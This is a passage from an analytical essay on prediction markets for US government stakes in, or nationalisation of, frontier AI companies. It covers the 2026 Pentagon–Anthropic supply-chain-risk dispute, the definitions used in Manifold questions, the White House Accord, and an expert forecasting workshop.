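Because the contract requires stakes in both companies, it costs less than a contract on either company alone. If the government took 5% of OpenAI, the contract would not pay out until the government had also taken or announced a stake of at least 1% in Anthropic. The government probably would not have to hold both stakes at the same time, since crossing the threshold once is enough. For example, it could buy 1% of OpenAI in 2027, sell it, and buy 1% of Anthropic in 2028.

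How much less a contract on both stakes is worth than a contract on one depends on how closely the two events are linked. Separate contracts on OpenAI and Anthropic might each trade at 40 cents, with the same deadline and rules. A contract on both would then be worth 16 cents (0.4 × 0.4) if the events were independent, and 40 cents if the government would take either both stakes or neither. It could be worth nothing if the government planned to choose only one company as a national champion.

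If the price for government shareholdings in both companies before 20 January 2029 is 49%, the chance for each one must be at least 49%, and the chance for at least one of them is probably higher. A trader who put the chance for OpenAI at 60% would agree with that price only if she thought a shareholding in OpenAI would mean an 82% chance of one in Anthropic (0.49 / 0.60).

One reason to expect such a strong link is that Altman's plan would cover all the leading companies, and Sanders's tax would leave them no choice. Another is that a president who wanted a share of the profits from AI would have little reason to stop at one company. But Anthropic had not discussed a stake by July, and it needs the money less than OpenAI does. OpenAI's internal documents project losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, according to Lichtenberg, while Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter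 in mid-2026 and has since raised its record sum from the public. The 16% price for the end of 2026 therefore looks high. Anthropic was not in talks in early July, and a yes outcome required it to be part of a deal, or at least an announcement, within six months.

Now that Anthropic is listed, the government can buy its shares on the open market without asking the company, if it has the legal authority and the money. Kalshi includes the SEC's Schedule 13D and 13G filings among its evidence, but US law generally requires these only from investors who own more than 5% of a listed company. A 1% purchase might therefore produce no such filing, and the contract would then depend on an official choosing to announce the purchase.

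Because the contract pays out only if the government owns part of both companies, its price also doesn't show which company caused a change. If the price falls by ten cents, traders may have learned that OpenAI's talks had failed or that Anthropic had refused to join. Separate contracts on each company, with the same deadlines, would show which one it was. The conditional probabilities in the table have the same problem, because "not before" includes futures in which the government already owns part of OpenAI but not yet part of Anthropic.

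### Ownership without control

Markets on government shareholdings avoid most of the borderline cases that make the Kalshi control contract hard to price. A percentage in an official announcement leaves little to interpret, so traders who disagree about a 1% stake mostly disagree about what the government will do. Some doubts remain about warrants, trusts and letters of intent, but they concern a small number of unusual deals.

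However, the answer is much less important. A 1% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $8.5 billion and, unless a separate agreement added rights, would carry 1% of the votes. Its owner could not choose the directors, delay a model or redirect research. Sacks's fear of a fusion between companies and government could still come true, because officials who profit from a company may regulate it more gently or pressure its managers privately. But the contract does not measure this influence, which would come from the government's other powers.

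The markets would pay nothing for some stronger forms of government influence. A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel is a negligible percentage of the equity. The September accord, which covers audits and board oversight, gives more influence over the companies' management than a passive 1% holding would, but it involves no shares. The markets would pay the same dollar for Sanders's 50% tax as for a donated 1%, even though the tax would bring votes and board seats. The 50% stake would be one share short of meeting the EITI's definition of a state-owned company.

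A price of 49% on a government stake of 1% in both companies therefore does not set a lower or upper bound on the probability of government control. Kalshi's template leaves the percentage blank, and a contract that set it to "above 50%" would come much closer to pricing hard nationalisation.

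## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, as seen in market prices

In early 2026 the US government put far more pressure on Anthropic than a 1% shareholding would allow, though it owned no part of the company. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude models and blacklisted the company when it refused. Traders were already betting on Anthropic's future value, so their prices give a rough idea of how much damage they expected.

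### From a contract clause to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses", according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

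On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

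Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. His post also barred all military contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". But the formal letter, dated 3 March, excluded Anthropic only from supplying national security systems. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted at the time that Hegseth's post went several steps beyond what a designation requires.

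### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and a company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. Other parts of the Act let the government lend money to suppliers, commit to buying their output and demand information from them. President Biden used the information power in a 2023 executive order that made developers of the largest AI models report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The original Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

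It is unclear whether the Act covers what Hegseth wanted. The government's best argument is that it would have been ordering a product Anthropic already sold. The two bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used Claude. But the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term of sale. The government could have replied that the terms were negotiable, because Anthropic had already relaxed that policy for the military.

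The government would have had a harder time ordering changes to the model itself. Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and removing those refusals would mean training a different model, which is a bigger demand than delivering an existing product sooner. Anthropic could also have argued that its choices about how Claude behaves are speech protected by the First Amendment. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so the courts did not have to settle these questions. An order under the Act would have left Anthropic's owners and managers in place, so whether it would count as nationalisation depends on the definition.

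### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

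The appeals court in Washington, DC, reviewed the designation under the other statute, a 2018 law on supply chain security. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude created a security risk, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. They also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

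On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

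The Pentagon still treats Anthropic as a supply chain risk, but the practical effect is narrower than Hegseth's post implied. After the first rulings in April, MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that other agencies could still work with Anthropic.

### How prices moved

Anthropic was still a private company in February, so it had no share price. Ventuals, a cryptocurrency platform, offered a substitute called a perpetual future, a contract with no fixed expiry date. Its price was meant to follow Anthropic's value. Buyers gain if the implied value rises, and neither side has to own any shares. *Mantic Monday*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained that the contract would settle when Anthropic listed its shares, so traders were in effect forecasting its value at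 that point. Their forecast was well above the $380 billion valuation from Anthropic's latest funding round (Fortune, 2026).

Polymarket had a simpler contract on whether Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026. The table shows both markets around the announcement on Friday 27 February. Astral Codex Ten and Blockworks' *The 24/7 messenger* give slightly different accounts of the Ventuals price.

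| Market | Before | Low point | After the rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventuals, from Astral Codex Ten | $550bn | $475bn | $550bn |
| Ventuals, from Blockworks | $540bn | $475bn | $540bn by Sunday, then $560bn |
| Polymarket, $500bn or more in 2026 | 90% | 76% | 83% |

The first fall on Ventuals was about 14%. That would make sense to a trader who thought a narrow designation was harmless but saw a 14% chance that Anthropic would lose all its value. Some commentators feared that outcome. Anthropic runs its models mostly in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, at least two of which have military contracts. If Hegseth could have forced them to drop Anthropic, it could not have remained a leading AI company. Over the weekend, lawyers argued that the law didn't support his reading, and Anthropic told customers that a designation would affect only work on Pentagon contracts.

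The Polymarket price recovered only half of its fall, while the Ventuals price recovered fully. Both could be right, because the Ventuals price tracks something like an average value, while the Polymarket price depends only on the chance of passing $500 billion. If the dispute made both a disaster and a great success more likely, the average could stay the same while the chance of passing $500 billion fell.

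### From a price move to the effect of a policy

Economists often estimate a policy's effect on a company from the change in its share price when the policy is announced. The change understates the effect if traders had partly expected the announcement, because the earlier price already reflected some of it.

Suppose Anthropic is worth A without a designation and B with one, and traders beforehand give the designation a probability of q. The price is (1 − q) × A + q × B before the announcement and B afterwards, so it moves by (1 − q) × (B − A). Dividing that move by (1 − q) gives the designation's full effect, B − A.

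If traders had put the chance of a designation at 30% (q = 0.3), the $75 billion fall on Ventuals implies a full effect of 75/0.7, or about $107 billion. Anthropic would have been worth $582 billion if traders had known there would be no designation, and $475 billion with one. The earlier price of $550 billion is the average of the two, weighted 70% and 30%. The same calculation turns the 14-point fall on Polymarket into a full effect of 20 points, so the chance of a $500 billion valuation would have been 96% without a designation and 76% with one.

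The result depends heavily on q, which is hard to know. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) had reported the threat to end the relationship 12 days earlier, so q was certainly above zero. By the evening of 26 February, after Amodei's refusal, an attentive trader could reasonably have put q above 50%.

| Value of q | Full effect on Ventuals | Full effect on Polymarket |
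|---|---|---|
| 0% | $75bn | 14 points |
| 30% | $107bn | 20 points |
| 50% | $150bn | 28 points (impossible) |
| 80% | $375bn | 70 points (impossible) |

The last two Polymarket figures are impossible because they would put the chance of a $500 billion valuation without a designation above 100%. If the designation alone caused the fall from 90% to 76%, q was at most about 42%. If traders thought a designation was more likely than that, something else must have contributed to the fall, perhaps surprise at how broad Hegseth's ban was or panic selling by some traders.

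The formula also assumes that the only alternative to a designation was no action, but Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Suppose traders had seen a 60% chance of no action, a 30% chance of a designation and a 10% chance of an order under the Act, which would have cut Anthropic's value to $400 billion. The value with no action would then have to be $612.5 billion for the average to be $550 billion, and the designation's full effect would be about $138 billion instead of $107 billion. The effect is larger because relief that Hegseth had not used the Act would have offset part of the bad news on 27 February.

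### First reaction or rebound

All these estimates use the first fall in prices. If the price after the rebound is the better measure, the effect on Ventuals is zero for any value of q, and the effect on Polymarket at q = 0.3 is 10 points. Which measure is better depends on why prices recovered.

If traders first misread Hegseth's post and then corrected themselves, the later price is better because it reflects what the designation did. But that price may also reflect other events that weekend. OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon, and the United States was bombing Iran. Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store, up from 120th in January, apparently because people admired Anthropic's stance. The dispute brought in these extra customers, so they belong in an estimate of its total effect on Anthropic. However, counting them would understate how much a designation harms a company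 that gets no publicity from it.

Waiting longer makes the problem worse, because Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that the growth would hide almost any loss from the designation. Its run-rate revenue, meaning its current revenue scaled up to a full year, was $14 billion on 12 February and had passed $47 billion by late May, according to Legis1. The government nevertheless argued in court that Anthropic's rising valuation counted against the company's claim of irreparable harm. Lin rejected the argument, saying that the rise reflected her order suspending the measures. The order cannot directly explain the first rebound on Ventuals, which came more than three weeks earlier, but traders may have expected a court to step in.

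### A reversible policy in a small market

Traders expected the courts to help Anthropic. In early March, a prediction market gave the designation only a 28% chance of remaining in place, according to Astral Codex Ten. Anthropic's price after the announcement therefore reflected a designation that would probably not last, which is a much smaller threat than a permanent one.

Astral Codex Ten guessed that government contracts made up about 5% of Anthropic's business and contracts with military contractors another 5%. If a lasting designation destroyed all of that business, and the company's value fell in proportion, the loss would be roughly $55 billion. A 28% chance that the designation would last would then lower the price by about $15 billion. If traders had already put the probability of a designation at 30%, the price would have fallen by only about $11 billion on the day. The two accounts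 of where the Ventuals price started differ by about that much, so a full recovery is compatible with a loss of $55 billion if the designation lasts, or with no loss.

The loss could also be larger. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". This is Anthropic's own estimate, made in its lawsuit, but Lin noted that the government had not rebutted it.

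Ventuals was also poorly suited to detecting small effects. When a future follows a listed share, professional traders can buy one and sell the other whenever their prices diverge. They could not easily do that before Anthropic went public, so the price depended on whoever was trading on the platform that weekend. Traders in perpetual futures often use borrowed money, and a falling price can force them to sell, which pushes the price down further. A sharp drop and quick recovery could come from forced selling as easily as from new information.

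The September ruling made a lasting designation more likely, but the price change on its announcement is a poor second measure of the effect because traders had again been warned. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges seemed sceptical of Anthropic's case at the hearing on 19 May. If traders then put the chance of a Pentagon win at 70%, the announcement would have moved the price by only 30% of the ruling's full effect.

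A contract on the lawsuit could have supplied that probability, but only if it was carefully worded. A contract on whether any court would overturn the designation could have paid Yes after Lin's ruling in August, even though the Washington court upheld the Pentagon's action a month later. The terms would have needed to specify the statute, the court, and whether a ruling counts while an appeal is pending.

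## Detailed definitions: the Manifold questions on nationalisation

A longer definition can settle in advance many of the disputes that Kalshi's one-sentence rule on control leaves to its staff. The forecaster Nathan Young wrote one in December 2024 for the Manifold question *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, which has twelve contracts that run until 1 January 2030. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each have a "hard" and a "soft" nationalisation contract. Another pair covers any other frontier AI firm, and the last pair covers any frontier AI company at all. In September 2025 the price was 47% for at least one hard nationalisation and 78% for at least one soft nationalisation.

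### Where the soft test comes from

In 2024, AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke described soft nationalisation as an alternative to a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher. He expected the US government to merge the leading laboratories into something like the Manhattan Project. Cheng and Katzke agreed with him about the government's motive. They thought private American laboratories would probably be the first to build AI that changes the military balance, and that the government would intervene because it has prioritised military superiority for decades.

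Cheng and Katzke disagreed that government control would take the form of a full takeover. They argued that officials would hesitate to take over the industry, because many of them credit private competition for the American lead. A takeover would also be very difficult, since companies like Google and Microsoft are worth more than $1 trillion each and have built their plans around their AI laboratories. Above all, the government would rarely need a takeover, because it could get most of what it wanted from narrower powers, such as resident inspectors, licences for large training runs, security clearances for researchers or a golden share. Cheng and Katzke expected officials to add these powers one by one as their security worries grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

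Cheng and Katzke based their case mostly on historical parallels and gave no probabilities. The case is weakest in its use of the word "nationalisation". Private nuclear power stations in the United States have federal licences, resident federal inspectors and strict security rules, yet few people would call them nationalised. Cheng and Katzke accepted that many of their measures would not count as nationalisation on their own, so anyone writing a prediction market contract on the idea has to decide how many measures together would count.

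### Young's two tests

Young's hard test can be met in two ways. The first is for the federal government to acquire majority ownership and voting rights, whether by buying the company, passing a law or absorbing it into an agency. The second is for the government to exercise comprehensive control without owning the company. At least three of four signs of such control should hold: all staff become federal employees with security clearances, the government appoints or approves the executives, it classifies and owns all the company's research, and it becomes the only legal distributor of the company's products.

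The soft test is met if the government has powers in at least two of three categories. One power is enough for a category.

| Category | Powers that count |
|---|---|
| Management | Permanent government liaisons with broad oversight; two or more voting board seats for government appointees; federal approval of executive appointments |
| Operations | Licences for large training runs; permits for large amounts of computing; approval of big contracts, foreign customers or sales to government; security clearances for some AI researchers; cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's standard ones; compulsory sharing of research before release |
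| Finance | Special shares with a veto over major decisions; more than 25% of the voting shares; a profit cap for private investors, or compulsory profit-sharing with the government |

A hard nationalisation also resolves the soft contract Yes, so the soft price should never be lower than the hard one.

Young's categories closely follow Cheng and Katzke's, which include a fourth for security. Young put clearances and cybersecurity under operations instead, which makes his test harder to meet. For example, a law that required both clearances and training licences would cover two of Cheng and Katzke's categories but only one of Young's.

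The test is still easy to meet in other ways. If Congress placed a permanent inspector in each laboratory and imposed strict cybersecurity rules, every soft contract would resolve YES, even though the laboratories would keep their owners, managers and products. A private nuclear power station would probably meet the test too. The 78% price is therefore partly a forecast of heavy but ordinary regulation.

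Companies reorganise often, so Young also wrote rules for successors. A contract on OpenAI covers its non-profit and for-profit arms, any organisation that inherits most of its staff and intellectual property, and any new entity formed by a merger or reorganisation involving its core AI team. If Congress set up a national laboratory and most of OpenAI's researchers moved there with their models, the hard contract would resolve YES, even though the government had never bought a share of OpenAI and an empty private company might still carry the name.

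If nobody can tell on 1 January 2030 whether a company meets a test, Young waits up to 30 days and then resolves the question No. This lowers the price a careful trader should pay for Yes, because a borderline case is likely to resolve No. Although classified research is one of Young's signs of hard nationalisation, a secret takeover would probably resolve No too, as on Kalshi, because he relies on government publications, company filings, court records and reputable news reports.

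### Faults in the drafting

The most obvious mistake is that the soft test names OpenAI, though it is supposed to apply to every company. Its main clause begins "OpenAI becomes subject to direct federal oversight". Read literally, a soft contract on Google DeepMind would resolve YES whenever OpenAI met the two-category test, whatever happened to DeepMind. The DeepMind contract should then trade about as high as the OpenAI one, or higher. In September 2025 it traded at 39%, against 49% for OpenAI, so traders were apparently reading "OpenAI" as "the relevant company", which is surely what Young meant.

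Other faults could change a payout:

- Young defines a frontier company by models with over 1 trillion parameters, over $10 million in training compute and over 10^24 operations, but omits both "and" and "or". If one condition is enough, the definition takes in many firms. If a company must meet all three, it could fall outside the definition in practice by keeping its parameter count secret.
- The profit cap does not have to come from the government. OpenAI itself capped its investors' returns when Young wrote the question, so on a literal reading it already met the finance category. The reference to "federal oversight" at the top of the test points the other way.
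- Musk has since merged xAI into SpaceX, which needs export licences for much of its rocket business. The successor rules may therefore bring in government approval of foreign customers that has nothing to do with AI.
- The two categories might or might not have to overlap in time. Inspectors could leave in 2027, a year before licensing began.

A bigger problem is that the operations category leaves out the most direct kind of control, an order telling the company what to do. Suppose the United States copied the British Steel law and let an official direct OpenAI's board and workforce. None of the listed operational powers would apply, and the government would hold no shares, so the arrangement could fail the soft test. Most people would call this comprehensive control, which would satisfy the hard test and therefore the soft one. But OpenAI's staff would not be federal employees, its research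 might not be classified, and it could still sell its own products, so the case would show at most one of Young's four signs. Young introduces these signs with "such as", and the result would depend on whether he treated them as examples or requirements.

### A rival based on judgement

Another Manifold author asked only about OpenAI, in *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*, and defined control by a principle instead of a checklist. Control means having or exercising direct managerial authority over the company or its major technologies. It must be dominant but need not be complete. The author promises to use reasonable judgement on edge cases and gives examples of what would and would not count.

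This question would clearly resolve Yes if the US passed its own version of the British Steel law, if federal officials made up a majority of the board, or if there were credible reports that the government consistently directed the chief executive's major decisions. Government purchases of OpenAI's services would not count, even under a special contract, because access to the services does not give the government authority over the company. An FBI raid alone would not count either.

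Two of the examples stretch the word "control". The contract pays if the government forcibly shuts OpenAI down, which would leave no laboratory to run. It also pays if an agency such as the National Security Agency copies OpenAI's technology. If the copying were secret, OpenAI could carry on as before while the government ran its own version of the model. The contract's price includes both outcomes, so it doesn't give a separate probability that officials will manage OpenAI.

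The question also covers all branches of state governments, so it might resolve Yes if a California judge ordered OpenAI to close. Successful and consistent pressure on the chief executive counts, but a free choice to work with the government does not. This distinction is harder to apply because the same agreement could fit either description, depending on what reporters learned about the negotiations.

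### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed such an agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino describes its four layers of checks. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and try to make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure problems get fixed.

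The accord imposes no legal duties, though it leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was only a start. David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The administration did not set dates until 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The White House said only that the board committees will "aim" to meet by the January date (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Stan also reports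 that the director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed the dates with the companies.

The outside auditor resembles the permanent liaison in Young's management category, but the company chooses and hires the auditor, which is not part of the government. The board committee has no government appointees. Young's rules on cybersecurity and research sharing must be compulsory, and the accord is voluntary. The accord therefore fits none of the three categories.

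### Testing both definitions on events

The table applies each test as if it covered the company concerned, because Intel is not a frontier AI developer and the rival question covers only OpenAI. The last four rows are hypothetical.

| Event | Young, hard | Young, soft | Rival question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government takes about 10% of Intel | No | No | No |
| The government takes 5% of OpenAI, as proposed | No | No | No |
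| The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic | No | No | No |
| Six companies sign the White House Accord | No | No | No |
| The Pentagon forces cloud companies to drop Anthropic | No | No | No clear answer |
| The Pentagon orders Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions | No | No | No clear answer |
| A law adds resident inspectors and strict cybersecurity rules | No | Yes | No |
| A law lets officials direct a laboratory's board and staff | No clear answer | No clear answer | Yes |

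Both stakes fall well short of Young's 25% threshold. The 5% stake in OpenAI could still meet the finance category if the government made every laboratory hand over shares, rather than accepting them as a gift, because someone could call its dividends compulsory profit-sharing. The contract would still require a second category.

The blacklisting of Anthropic shows that a government can seriously harm a company without controlling it. The designation restricts who may use Claude and for what purposes, which is close to Young's "approval of sales to government", but it is a ban, not a system of approval. Under the rival question, pressure must be successful and consistent to count. Anthropic kept two of its restrictions, so the Pentagon's pressure was at best partly successful.

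Hegseth's original post would have been harder to judge if it had made the cloud companies drop Anthropic, because the rival question's author would have had to decide whether cutting off a company's suppliers counts as forcibly shutting it down. The threatened order under the Defense Production Act is also unclear, because it would have overridden Anthropic on one important decision, and the author requires dominant control.

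Young's soft test applies to a company's whole situation, however, so a series of small measures can add up to a Yes even if each is a No. OpenAI is the most likely example. It has signed the accord and proposed to give the government shares. It may also be sharing unreleased work with officials under a federal framework for reviewing frontier models, which followed an executive order of 2 June 2026. The framework is voluntary, but the White House had not published it by September, when a group of advocates complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) about a confidential process that gives the government priority access. If access were compulsory in practice, it could meet the operations category. If the government also took a compulsory share of profits, OpenAI would arguably meet two of the three categories. The case for each would be weak, and an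 unclear outcome resolves No, but Cheng and Katzke expected soft nationalisation to happen through a build-up of small measures like these.

### Whether the prices fit together

Each of Young's twelve contracts has its own price, and the prices are consistent with each other only if traders make them so. The table gives the prices from September 2025, when nine people had traded. Because every hard nationalisation also counts as a soft one, dividing the hard price by the soft price gives the chance of a hard nationalisation if there is a soft one.

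| Company | Soft | Hard | Hard, if soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier AI company | 78% | 47% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 21% | 43% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 39% | 19% | 49% |
| xAI | 56% | 30% | 54% |
| Any other frontier AI firm | 64% | 39% | 61% |

The prices in the last column are hard to reconcile with the theory behind the question. Cheng and Katzke thought full nationalisation would be a last resort, but the prices imply that it follows or happens directly in about half the cases. A trader who believed their argument should have been buying No on the hard contracts.

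The price in the first row should be consistent with the five below it, since "any" pays exactly when at least one of the others does. If the five hard nationalisations were independent, the chance that none happens would be 0.79 × 0.75 × 0.81 × 0.70 × 0.61, or about 20%, so "any" should have cost about 80%. If instead every takeover included a company from the "other" entry, the most likely of the five, "any" should have cost 39%, the lowest price consistent with the other five. The actual price was 47%, much closer to the second figure, which implies that the government would tend to nationalise the companies together or not at all.

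The five prices also imply how many takeovers to expect if there is at least one. They add up to 134%, so traders expected an average of 1.34 of the five entries to pay out. All of those payouts happen in the 47% of futures with at least one takeover, so the average in those futures is 1.34/0.47, or nearly 2.9. If the five entries were independent, it would be about 1.7.

Such a strong link is reasonable, because a war or a new law would probably affect all the laboratories at once. The accord, which covers all four named companies, is a mild example. But the link may also exist only because traders neglected the questions. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030* (2024), a copy of Young's question, put soft nationalisation of any company at 75%, but "other" at only 34% and xAI at 25%. If the remaining three companies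 were no higher than xAI, the chance for any company would be at most 79% if their fates were independent, so those forecasters treated the companies as nearly unrelated. There were only three forecasters, though, so this is weak evidence for either view.

### Differently worded questions

Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* had nine traders and stood at 23% in September 2025, less than half of Young's 47% for hard nationalisation of any company. It resolves YES if the government "assumes ownership or control" of a major AI laboratory, which sounds at least as broad as Young's hard test. It lists the 2008 federal takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a precedent, so temporary control of a failing company would probably count.

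The earlier deadline explains about a third of the gap. At a constant yearly risk, 47% before 2030 corresponds to about 39% before 2029. The choice of companies could explain the rest. A "major AI laboratory" must be a leading organisation that works primarily on AI, which excludes many firms in Young's "other" entry. If every takeover of his four named companies included xAI, the chance that at least one of them is taken over would be only 30%, the price for xAI alone. That corresponds to about 24% before 2029, almost exactly the price of the second question. The two prices are therefore compatible only if traders had the strange expectation that any takeover of a leading laboratory would include xAI.

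Some prices were harder to reconcile. In January 2025, a related question shown with Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* put the chance that the United States or Britain would nationalise a frontier laboratory by 2035 at 44%. Young's hard contract for any company stood at 45% that month, although it covered one government rather than two and had a deadline five years earlier. If both questions meant the same thing by nationalisation, a trader could have bought Yes on the first and No on the second for 99 mana and been certain of getting at least 100 back. Few people would make that trade for a guaranteed profit of one mana in up to ten years, especially with the risk that the definitions differ.

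### How current the prices are

The prices on Young's question have barely moved since he opened it. In January 2025, Manifold showed a 78% chance of soft nationalisation of any company. CoinRithm's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, a page that collects prices, showed 78.6% in June 2026, from 12 forecasters. No soft nationalisation happened in those 17 months, so if the yearly risk had stayed the same, the price would have fallen to about 66%. A price of 78.6% implies that the yearly risk rose from about 26% to about 35%.

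It is more likely that few traders looked at the contracts than that they raised their estimates because of the government's stakes and its dispute with Anthropic. Between January and September 2025, traders bet a total of 735 mana across all twelve contracts, less than the 1,000 mana that Manifold gives each new user. In the same period, Young narrowed the "any company" label to "any frontier AI company" after a commenter asked whether the data-analysis firm Palantir qualified. A narrower event can't be more likely, so the hard price should have stayed the same or fallen, but it rose from 45% to 47%.

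The question on control of OpenAI has attracted more traders, with 88 by February 2026. Its price jumped by 15 points when Aschenbrenner published his prediction in June 2024. It was 37% in November 2024, 30% in April 2025 and 21% in February 2026. The passage of time explains only about 7 points of that 16-point fall, so traders had become more sceptical of a takeover. The question covers nearly everything in Young's hard test, and also counts forced closure and copied models. The price on Young's question about hard nationalisation of OpenAI, which was also 21% but came from a tenth as many traders five months earlier, was therefore probably too high by February 2026.

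## Estimates made without a market: an expert workshop and the historical record

Young's question has had too few traders to show much about what well-informed people expect. Researchers have also asked such people directly and counted how often governments took control in the past.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney's *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a three-hour online workshop run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. The organisers listed 82 possible participants, invited 26 and ended up with eleven: six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy. The specialists had experience at the CIA, the Department of Defense and the government divisions of two large AI companies, among other places. On average, participants gave a 34% chance that a US government-led project will build the first AI system that makes AI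 research ten times faster. The forecasters averaged 28% and the specialists 40%.

### What the workshop asked

The organisers called this system AIR-10. It has to speed up progress in algorithms and model designs, so faster chips don't count. In principle, someone could test a candidate by giving some research teams ten weeks without any AI built after 2022, and others one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which team produced them. If nobody runs this test, a panel of AI experts would decide whether the system qualifies.

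Participants had to assume that someone in the United States develops the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035. A project counts as government-led if the government decides when to start and stop developing the model and acquires the finished model to use as it likes. The government does not have to own the company. A project would not count if the president could halt a training run but the company kept the model, or if a company developed a model alone and was then legally required to give the government a copy.

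Working alone, each participant first gave an estimate and their reasons. They then saw each other's answers under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and gave a final estimate. The organisers averaged the final estimates without asking for a consensus. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the estimate an ideal forecaster would give with all available information. The average range was 11% to 61%, and it was no narrower after the discussion. Most participants' final estimates were close to their first ones.

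The 34% also assumes that the first AIR-10 is American and arrives by 2035. Someone who gives that an 80% chance should put the chance of a government-led AIR-10 by 2035 at 27% (0.80 × 0.34).

Participants' main reason for a higher estimate was rivalry with China. As reasons for a lower one, four expected the government to leave development to private companies, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government could set up a project. Given the last argument, the same news could move the workshop's estimate and a market price in opposite directions. If AI research sped up sharply, traders might expect officials to intervene sooner and bid up a contract on government control before 2030. The workshop's participants might lower their estimate, because the government would have less time to get involved before the first AIR-10.

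### Why a nationalisation contract would miss most of the 34%

The participants divided their estimate among five kinds of project. The last column shows whether each kind meets the definition of hard nationalisation, which is majority ownership or comprehensive control of a company.

| Project | Chance | Hard nationalisation? |
|---|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% | Only if it takes them over |
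| One private laboratory agrees to build the system under contract | 9% | No |
| A government laboratory builds it from start to finish | 4% | Only if the laboratory was once private |
| The government takes over one private laboratory's project midway | 4% | Usually |
| The government legally compels one private laboratory to build it | 3% | No |

A contract on hard nationalisation would exclude the second and last rows, which make up 12 of the 34 points. Part of the fourth row might not count either, because the government could take only the half-trained model and leave the company in private hands.

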